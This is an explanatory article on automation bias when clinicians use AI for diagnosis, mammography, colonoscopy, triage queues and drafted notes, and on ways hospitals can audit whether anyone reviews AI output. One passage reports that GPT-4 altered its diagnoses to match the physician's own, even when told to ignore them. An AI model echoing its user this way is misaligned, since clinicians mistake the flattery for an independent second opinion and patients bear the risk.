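Radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses equally often whether they saw detailed reasoning or almost none. The reasoning seems to protect against following wrong diagnoses only when compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw reasoning also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right. If they had been checking each step, faulty reasoning should have made them hesitate.

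These percentages come from few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in five of the 20 cases when it gave only a diagnosis, seven when it ranked five diagnoses, and four when it reasoned step by step. Some of those cases may have been harder than others, and a radiologist may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help.

Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasoning also averaged 189 words, which would take about 48 seconds to read at the speed assumed earlier for notes, compared with about 16 seconds for a diagnosis with little explanation.

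It is unclear why the ranked list did so badly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so the radiologist picks from it and stops thinking of others. Doctors also use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early, but they come up with those lists themselves.

Other research also gives little reason to expect explanations to help people catch errors. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which people without clinical training followed AI advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or bad. They also cite a study of antidepressant choices in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased output from the model greatly reduced the benefit to physicians, and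 adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

One explanation is that clinicians use the output to confirm what they already think. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. The clinicians entered plenty of detail, scanned the reply for a single confirming cue and moved on. They criticised the AI's reasoning more when they saw it as a visual layout they could inspect and compare, or when the model played a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. The study was too small to show whether closer engagement led to better decisions, but it suggests that a long paragraph of reasons is a poor format for a clinician seeking one fact.

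### Advice before or after the clinician's own answer

Clinicians may read AI advice less critically if they see it before forming their own judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI advice when they saw it first. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

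Deferring is a problem only when the advice is worse than the physician's own answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared giving AI advice before and after physicians had answered. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with detailed instructions. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps first. In the other, physicians wrote their own answers using sources such as Google or PubMed, pasted them into the system, and could revise them after seeing the AI's response.

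| Who answered | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% | not reported |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This would be expected if physicians defer to advice they see first, because the AI's answers were better than theirs on average.

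The gain from 75% to 82% may not be entirely due to the AI's response. It compares the same physicians' answers before and after they saw that response, and some of them might have improved just by looking at the case again. After physicians saw the AI's response, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The system could also combine the physician's and the AI's answers in a table, marking where they agreed and critiquing each diagnosis. Physicians who had answered first saw this comparison immediately after the AI's recommendations, while the others could choose to open it. Because both groups had access to it, the trial can't show how much the comparison helped. An earlier study with the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4 found no significant benefit, and Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their design. But 32% of physicians in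 the earlier study had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

When the physician answered first, the AI unexpectedly changed its own answer to match. Its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with one of 29 when the AI went first. This sometimes happened even when the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's input. A physician who sees the AI agree will naturally take that as an independent second opinion, when the AI may only be repeating the physician's own. Software could avoid this by having the model answer before it receives the physician's diagnoses and hiding that answer until the physician has finished.

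### The cost of making clinicians commit first

Cognitive forcing designs make users think or commit to a judgement before they see or accept the AI's answer. One version requires users to give their own answer first. Others might delay the advice or show it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on these designs, concludes that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

They also take time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first spent 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 43 did not follow the procedure on every case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers. Excluding those six, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or 15%. At that rate, a doctor who consulted the AI on 20 cases a day would spend an extra half hour.

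These six physicians had a facilitator on the call and were paid at least $100 for the hour. A tired doctor on a ward would have more reason to skip the step, perhaps by typing a single letter to unlock the AI's answer. Doctors in hospitals already do something similar when they must give a reason for overriding an alert and choose the default option.

Physicians in the trial didn't seem to mind the extra work. About 95% in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily practice. They had volunteered for a study of AI, though, and used the tool for only an hour.

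This trial also used the AI's real answers, with no planted errors, so it measured the drawbacks of committing first better than the benefits. The Imperial physicians had committed to a dose before they saw the advice, which may have helped them recognise an extreme one, but everyone in that experiment did so, so there was no comparison group. A hospital might reasonably reserve the extra step for decisions that can safely wait a minute and where following bad advice would be dangerous.

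### Wrong advice given to AI-trained physicians

Training is an alternative that adds no step to each case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Everyone had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

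Physicians who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of each planted error, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the 11.6-point gap in average scores means a drop of about 23 points on the three cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did may have been around 33 points. A 20-hour course did not make physicians immune to these errors, but it may still have helped, since the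 trial had no untrained group for comparison.

It is less clear that automation bias was the cause. Doctors also make worse diagnoses when a laboratory mislabels a blood sample or a colleague's letter lists the wrong drug. The trial had no third group that received the same errors attributed to a colleague or a textbook, so it couldn't show a bias specific to automation. Doctors may well be easier to mislead with AI, since Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI advice influenced decisions more than human advice did.

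The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would be better off ignoring ChatGPT. That depends on how often ChatGPT is wrong. If correct advice raised a physician's score on a case by 10 points and wrong advice lowered it by 20, the physician would gain on average as long as fewer than a third of the answers were wrong. In the trial, half of the advice given to the flawed group was deliberately wrong.

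### When checking makes the decision better

How closely a clinician should check advice therefore depends on how accurate the AI is compared with that clinician. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that adding a human check can lower performance where AI alone is more accurate. It cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The results above are mostly consistent with this argument. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment, and physicians working with the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues did not outperform the AI alone.

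A check can fail by letting bad advice through or by rejecting good advice. Suppose a dosing system makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, and physicians respond as they did at Imperial. They would stop about eight of the ten unsafe recommendations and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what they prescribe instead. If their own doses are as good as the AI's, the 287 rejections only waste time. If the AI's doses are better, the check prevents more harm than it causes only when following unsafe advice is at least 35 times as harmful as rejecting safe advice, which is possible with a drug like noradrenaline.

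How a model's accuracy compares with a clinician's also depends on the clinician. In the study of rare blood diseases, the model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. A specialist has good reason to override a model that a junior doctor should usually follow. The comparison can also change over time, because clinicians who rely on AI may lose some of their skill. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented this loss among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

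Doctors need to know whether the AI is right about a particular patient, which an average can't show. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the same group tried to provide that information. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

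Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising result here for helping doctors resist wrong advice, though the confidence interval is wide. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the colours. Physicians may also have followed the colours without examining the recommendations more closely, which helps only when the colours are right.

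Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect, because the researchers added them to ChatGPT's answer. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, the other models may make the same one, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. AI Consult similarly gave some faulty treatment plans a green check mark.

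## Image reading: marks, queue order and number of readers

A radiologist can check an AI mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, which is usually quicker than checking a page of diagnostic reasoning. But that check doesn't cover the rest of the image or the scans the software left unmarked.

AI can direct radiologists' attention within a scan by marking a spot or drafting the report. It can also direct their attention between scans by changing the queue order or setting how many radiologists read each scan.

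| What the AI does | More likely to get a careful look | Less likely to get one |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a spot | The marked spot | The rest of the image, and images with no marks |
| Drafts the report | Findings the draft mentions | Findings the draft omits |
| Reorders the queue | Flagged scans, which the radiologist reads sooner | Unflagged scans, which wait longer |
| Sets the number of readers | High-risk scans, which two people read | Low-risk scans, where no second reader can catch a miss |

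### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared how radiologists at three levels of experience read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product. The suggestions were categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
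|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in real screening could mean more tests for healthy women.

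These figures compare mammograms that had right AI suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, not reading with and without AI, so the gap includes any help from the right suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. A colleague's wrong opinion might do similar damage. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

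A BI-RADS category applies to the whole examination, so unlike a mark on the image, it doesn't give the radiologist a particular spot to check. Experienced readers may resist false marks better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. When the software marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. It fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

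### Cancers the software doesn't mark

Experience seems to protect readers less when the software misses something. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI product. The software missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

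On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the software falsely marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% when they worked alone to 39% when they used the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on it when they worked alone, but only two did when they could see the software's three false marks. Those marks had suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

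The software shifted readers' assessments in the same direction in a Swedish experiment. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. With AI, they changed 168 assessments from suspicious to unsuspicious and six the other way. Of the 168 changes, 111 were correct, but the other 57 were for women with cancer. The radiologists dropped 8% of suspected calcium deposits, compared with 17% to 29% of suspected distortions in the breast tissue, a subtler sign.

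After the radiologists discussed the suspicious cases, 71 more healthy women avoided a recall with AI than without it. Using AI also led the radiologists to miss 39 cancers they had previously found and find 16 they had previously missed. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common cancer is. Half the women in this test set had cancer. In ordinary screening, where far fewer women do, a similar rise in specificity would spare far more healthy women a recall for each cancer missed.

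### Where readers look

The gaze data only partly support the idea that the NHS readers stopped searching when they saw no mark. On the cancers the software missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without, or about 11 fixations instead of 12 over a 25-second reading. That difference seems too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers.

Readers can also look at a cancer and dismiss it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study of missed lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked near the nodule. In another 25%, they looked for less than 0.6 seconds, and in the remaining 45% they looked for longer but still didn't report it. Telling radiologists to search more thoroughly won't help with an unmarked cancer in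 the last group, because they have already seen the spot and judged it harmless.

Taib and colleagues deliberately used many cases in which the software was wrong. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the readers had little experience with AI and all read without it first. The drop may therefore be a different size in routine screening. Hall adds that correct marks did not change how the readers' eyes moved.

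Other studies disagree about whether marks narrow the search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that readers were more accurate overall with AI. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* that these readers spent longer looking at the cancers with AI but covered less of the breast.

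Matsumoto and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment with chest X-rays. When a box correctly marked a nodule, three radiologists covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer than when they read without boxes. But all three had the boxes in their first session and not in their second, so unfamiliarity with the task may explain some of the longer, wider search.

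The three radiologists also differed widely, which the average does not show. On twelve X-rays with a nodule, the AI drew no box. One radiologist got eight of these right without the AI display and only two with it, while the other two improved slightly, from seven to eight and from five to seven. The radiologist who got worse had found 99% of the correctly marked nodules, but typically looked at only about half of the lung area on those X-rays, compared with 74% and 86% for the other two. This is weak evidence because there were so few X-rays, but a hospital that checked only its average performance could overlook a radiologist who relies this heavily on the boxes.

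### Marks during a colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the live video, and the doctor can immediately take a closer look. But the software can mark only what the camera shows, so it can't help with a growth behind a fold that the doctor never examines.

Marks help doctors find more growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it. Most of the gain in the first trial came from growths smaller than 10 millimetres. Doctors didn't spend longer examining the bowel. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed colorectal cancer.

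Doctors who have come to expect the marks may search less actively, and so less well, when they are absent. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months afterwards. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may also have been different after the change. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, and the link between the introduction of AI and lower detection remained.

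### Showing the mark after the first reading

A mark that appears only after radiologists have read the scan can't narrow their first search. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied software that works this way at 12 German screening sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). If a radiologist calls a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert shows the area of concern. The radiologist must then accept or reject the suggestion.

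This alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and further tests found cancer in 204. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, similar to the share of correct alerts from Epic's first sepsis model. But they appeared for fewer than one mammogram in 100, so they interrupted radiologists much less.

The radiologists also seem to have taken the alerts seriously. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert, compared with 30 seconds on those the software had not classified as either normal or highly suspicious, though the mammograms with alerts may also have been harder to read. A full assessment of the alert would need to count the cancers among the 1,156 suggestions that radiologists rejected.

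After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the control group. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so this was not a randomized trial. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the research.

Clinicians may delay seeing AI marks if they can choose when to view them. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024), dentists could switch the marks on and off while they looked for tooth decay on X-rays. On average, they first switched the marks on 44% of the way through and kept them on for 24% of the viewing time. They could therefore do much of their own search first, though nothing forced them to.

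### Drafted radiology reports

The dental software also listed its findings in words beside the X-ray. When dentists could use the AI, their eyes moved from this list to the image 912 times and back 896 times. They spent 8.4% of their time looking at parts of the screen other than the image, up from 4.9% without AI. The eye movements suggest the dentists compared the list with the X-ray, but don't show whether the comparison caught any mistakes.

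An AI-drafted radiology report turns such a list into full sentences. If the draft mentions a nodule in the right upper lung, the radiologist can check that spot. "No fracture" is harder to check because the radiologist has to search every visible bone. If the draft leaves out a fracture, there is no sentence to check, as with omissions in drafted notes. A draft report on a normal scan may consist mostly of statements that something is absent, so checking it properly can take nearly as much searching as writing the report from scratch.

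Research on marks is only indirect evidence about drafted reports. To test drafts directly, researchers could plant false findings, false statements that a finding is absent, and omissions in them, then compare radiologists who use the drafts with others who write their own reports. Eye tracking could show whether a radiologist who missed a fracture never looked at it or looked and accepted the draft anyway. Researchers would need to time both looking at the image and editing the text, since a draft could reduce typing but lengthen the search of the image.

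A hospital could also hide the draft until the radiologist has looked through the scan, as the German software does with its alert. This would keep the draft from influencing the radiologist's first search, but the draft might then save less time.

### What happens to scans lower in the queue

Changing the order of scans doesn't make the radiologist read any faster. If one scan moves forward, others have to wait longer.

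Suppose ten head scans are waiting and a radiologist reads one every six minutes. The third and eighth patients have bleeding in the brain. The software flags the eighth scan correctly and the fifth by mistake, but misses the third. The radiologist reads the flagged scans first.

| Scan | Finished in order of arrival | Finished with flagged scans first |
|---|---|---|
| Third: bleeding, not flagged | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
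| Fifth: no bleeding, flagged by mistake | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Eighth: bleeding, flagged | 48 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Average of the other seven | 33 minutes | 40 minutes |

The average wait for a result across all ten scans is 33 minutes, whether or not the software reorders the queue. With reordering, the eighth patient gets a result 36 minutes sooner, but the patient whose bleeding the software missed waits 12 minutes longer. Half of that delay comes from the scan the software flagged by mistake.

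The delay grows if new flagged scans keep arriving and moving ahead:

wait in hours = scans ahead ÷ (scans read per hour − flagged scans arriving per hour)

If clinicians read ten scans an hour, an unflagged scan with ten ahead of it waits an hour when no flagged scans arrive. Because flagged scans move ahead of it, the wait grows to 75 minutes if two arrive each hour and two hours if five do. A hospital can limit the wait by moving any scan to the front after a set time.

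Flags can speed up urgent care. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial at four stroke centres, where software detected blocked arteries on CT scans and the treatment team used a secure group chat. Among 243 treated patients, doctors started the clot-removal procedure about 11 minutes sooner. The trial tested the software and the messaging together, so either could have caused the gain. The result covers only patients who had the procedure, so it doesn't show whether other patients' scans waited longer.

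A flag can also affect how carefully radiologists read the remaining scans. The German screening software tagged 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each of these. The tag may have made them less careful, but mammograms that are clearly normal also take less time to read.

The control group allows a rough check on whether the normal tag led radiologists to miss cancers, because the software classified those mammograms too but didn't show radiologists the result. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group that would have had the tag (2.3 per 10,000). The difference is borderline statistically significant. But radiologists sent 5.2% of these mammograms for discussion with colleagues in the AI group and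 5.1% in the control group, and the AI group's share should have been lower if the tag had made them careless. The groups also weren't randomized, so the lower detection rate is a reason to investigate but not evidence that the tag caused misses.

### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need only one reader. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate AI risk scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

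*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. Reading 1,000 mammograms twice takes 2,000 readings. If only 100 need a second reader, the total is 1,100, or 45% less. The trial reported a 44% lower workload, so nearly all the saving probably came from dropping the second reader. This calculation leaves out reading time, which might be longer when a radiologist knows that nobody else will check the mammogram.

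In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results, including interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
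|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher as no worse than standard reading, so AI met that standard only narrowly. The results are good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers, but they don't establish a decrease, although Lund University, which led the trial, announced them as "fewer missed cancer cases".

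The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The table implies that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of about 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI.

MASAI assigned women at random, so both groups should have had similar numbers of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found with AI therefore probably would not have been diagnosed within two years without it. Finding them early could save lives if they would have grown by the next screening round. But some might never have caused harm, and women with those cancers would have been treated unnecessarily. MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

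The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of changing the number of readers. Marks may have helped the single reader find cancers that a second reader would otherwise have caught. A hospital that used the risk score to drop the second reader but didn't show the marks could not assume it would get the same results.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent reader and didn't show its results to the radiologists before they read the mammograms. This avoids automation bias in the first reading because the radiologist has no AI result to follow. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more).

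The German study also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read them all. Recalls would have fallen by 15%. But the programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the mammograms tagged normal.

### Why rare cancers are easier to miss

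Sorting mammograms by risk also changes how often a radiologist sees a cancer, and people miss targets more often when they are rare (the prevalence effect). In one laboratory experiment that Brunyé and colleagues describe, people found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 70% when 1% did. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

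A study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, cited by Brunyé and colleagues, also tested this at clinical rates. Readers saw the same medical images in a laboratory, where half of the cases were abnormal, and in their regular work, where fewer than 1% were. They missed substantially more abnormal cases in their regular work. This is fairly direct evidence that the effect occurs in clinical practice, though the two settings can differ in other ways, such as interruptions and time pressure.

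The Swedish experiment with 758 mammograms also fits the pattern. In routine screening, the original radiologists had found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, half of the women had cancer, and the study radiologists reading without AI found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to call a mammogram suspicious. But prevalence may explain only part of the change, because the study radiologists were different people and, unlike the original readers, had no access to the women's biopsy history.

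Removing low-risk mammograms from a list may do little to make cancer feel common in the rest. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe calculated that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing the low-risk half of the mammograms raises the rate in the rest to only 0.8%.

The change is much larger among the mammograms that the software tags as normal. In the German AI group, radiologists found one cancer in every 155 mammograms overall, but only one in about 7,700 of those tagged normal. The laboratory experiment didn't test target rates below 1%, so it can't show whether people miss even more when targets are this rare. If they do, the risk would be greatest where a single radiologist reads a separate list of low-risk mammograms.

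A hospital could reduce this risk by mixing low-risk and high-risk mammograms in the first reader's list and hiding the risk score until that reader has finished. The first reader would then encounter cancers at the usual rate and wouldn't see a "normal" tag that might lead them to hurry. The hospital could still send only the high-risk mammograms to a second reader, so it would still need fewer readings.

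## Auditing review, and the rules that depend on it

A hospital can find out whether anyone reads AI output by searching its logs, rechecking finished work, planting errors or collecting incident reports. Workflow changes, such as hiding a risk score until the radiologist has finished reading the images or sending each sepsis alert to a second person, don't by themselves show whether the output is read.

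| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | How staff could pass without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast responses | Alerts and drafts that nobody had time to read | Little, if the logs exist | Leave the window open |
| Unedited drafts | A clinician who has stopped making corrections | Little | Make a trivial edit |
| Random sample of signed notes | Errors that got through | Reviewers' time, stored recordings | Sign drafts that happen to be accurate |
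| Planted errors | The share of known errors that clinicians catch | Software, supervision, risk to patients | Learn what planted errors look like |
| Incident reports | Errors that somebody noticed | Little | Report nothing |

### Fast responses and unedited drafts

Logs are most useful for tracking one clinician's response to the same kind of output over time. If a nurse used to spend 12 seconds on a sepsis alert and now spends one, a manager has reason to ask what changed. The nurse may not be skimming, since practice also shortens response times.

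A hospital can calculate a minimum reading time for each draft. A 180-word note takes about 45 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs it five seconds after first opening it can't have read all of it. But a doctor can pass this test without reading the draft, for example by leaving it open during a ten-minute phone call.

Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, advises medical practices to track how many notes go out unedited, and to treat a physician who stops editing as a warning sign. This is an opinion from an analyst who writes for a billing company, but a hospital that knows how often its drafts contain errors can turn the advice into a calculation:

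share of notes signed with an uncorrected error ≥ share left unedited − share of drafts without errors

Physicians at UC Davis found no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated. Suppose a doctor with similar drafts leaves 90% of them unedited. Even if those include every error-free draft, at least 22% of the doctor's notes must contain an uncorrected error, though most of these errors would be minor. This calculation can't show that a doctor catches the errors, since a doctor who edits every draft may still leave them in.

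The share of error-free drafts also changes when the vendor updates its model, so the hospital has to estimate it again after each update. And if managers set a target for edits, doctors can meet it by replacing words with synonyms.

### Rechecking a random sample

A hospital can instead pick signed notes at random and have someone other than the clinician who signed compare each note with the transcript and the patient's record. Clinicians can't prepare for this check because they don't know which notes the hospital will pick.

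Suppose reviewers check 300 notes and find no serious error. The true rate may still be above zero. If a share p of all signed notes contains a serious error, the chance that 300 random notes include none is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p = 1%, this chance is 4.9%. A hospital with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore get a clean sample less than 5% of the time, which makes about 1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of notes gives almost the same answer, so a hospital needs about 3,000 clean notes to lower the bound to 0.1%. If the reviewers find one serious error in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

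At a hospital group whose clinicians sign 5,000 AI-drafted notes a day, an upper bound of 1% still allows for up to 50 serious errors daily. The bound also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, it doubles to 2%. And it describes the hospital as a whole, so one careless doctor could easily escape notice. Ten clean notes from a single doctor give an upper bound of 26%, which is close to useless.

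A clean sample doesn't prove that clinicians read the drafts, because accurate drafts pass whether or not anyone reads them. To measure how well clinicians check drafts, the reviewers would have to find the errors in the original drafts and count how many the clinicians corrected. At the UC Davis rate, 300 drafts would contain about 16 serious errors. If clinicians corrected 13 of them, the catch rate would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 54% to 96%.

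If each comparison takes ten minutes, checking 300 notes takes 50 hours. The hospital would also need to keep the recordings or transcripts for the sampled visits, and some AI scribes delete recordings automatically. AI could do part of the review, but the tests by Fox and colleagues suggest it would miss many omissions.

### Planting errors in live work

Serious errors are rare enough that a hospital would have to review hundreds of drafts to find a handful. Planting errors produces more cases, but researchers have mostly done this in simulations, such as the one with drafted replies to patients.

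In live care, a planted error must never reach the patient or the record. The software could intercept the draft when the clinician tries to sign it, reveal the mistake and restore the correct text. If that step fails, the hospital's own test will have put an error, such as a wrong dose, in a patient's chart.

Each doctor sees few planted errors. If one draft in 100 contains a planted error, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day sees one a week. After ten weeks, a doctor who has caught five of the ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. The method is therefore better for comparing departments or screen designs than for ranking doctors.

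Staff could also learn which errors to expect. If the hospital plants only wrong doses, doctors can check the doses and skip the rest, so the hospital should vary the errors and include omissions. It would be fairer to tell staff in advance that some drafts contain planted errors. The warning might make them read more carefully, and so might the planted errors, since people find targets more often when targets are less rare. Either effect would make the catch rate overstate how well staff check drafts when the hospital isn't testing them.

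### Incident reports

Incident reports are easy to collect, but they contain only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes errors from a warning by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. An AI scribe dropped the "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

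Patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. Stanciuc calls them the people least equipped to know what the note should have said. That seems right for the test result but not for the Prozac, because patients know which drugs they take. They may also remember what the consultant told them to do next, so patients who are shown their notes could catch some errors, including omissions, that a busy clinician misses.

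The Healthwatch cases show that such errors get past clinicians, but not how often. A hospital may have no incident reports because its staff are careful, or because neither staff nor patients ever check for errors. A sudden rise in reports may only mean that someone has told patients where to complain.

### What vendors and health systems monitor

Abridge, a company that makes AI scribes, told KFF Health News that after it releases a model it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments about note quality. The company also tests new versions against old ones, according to HealthDay (2026), which carried the report. Edits, ratings and comments are reasonable ways to find out what clinicians dislike about the notes, but they can't detect errors that clinicians miss, because clinicians won't correct or report what they haven't noticed.

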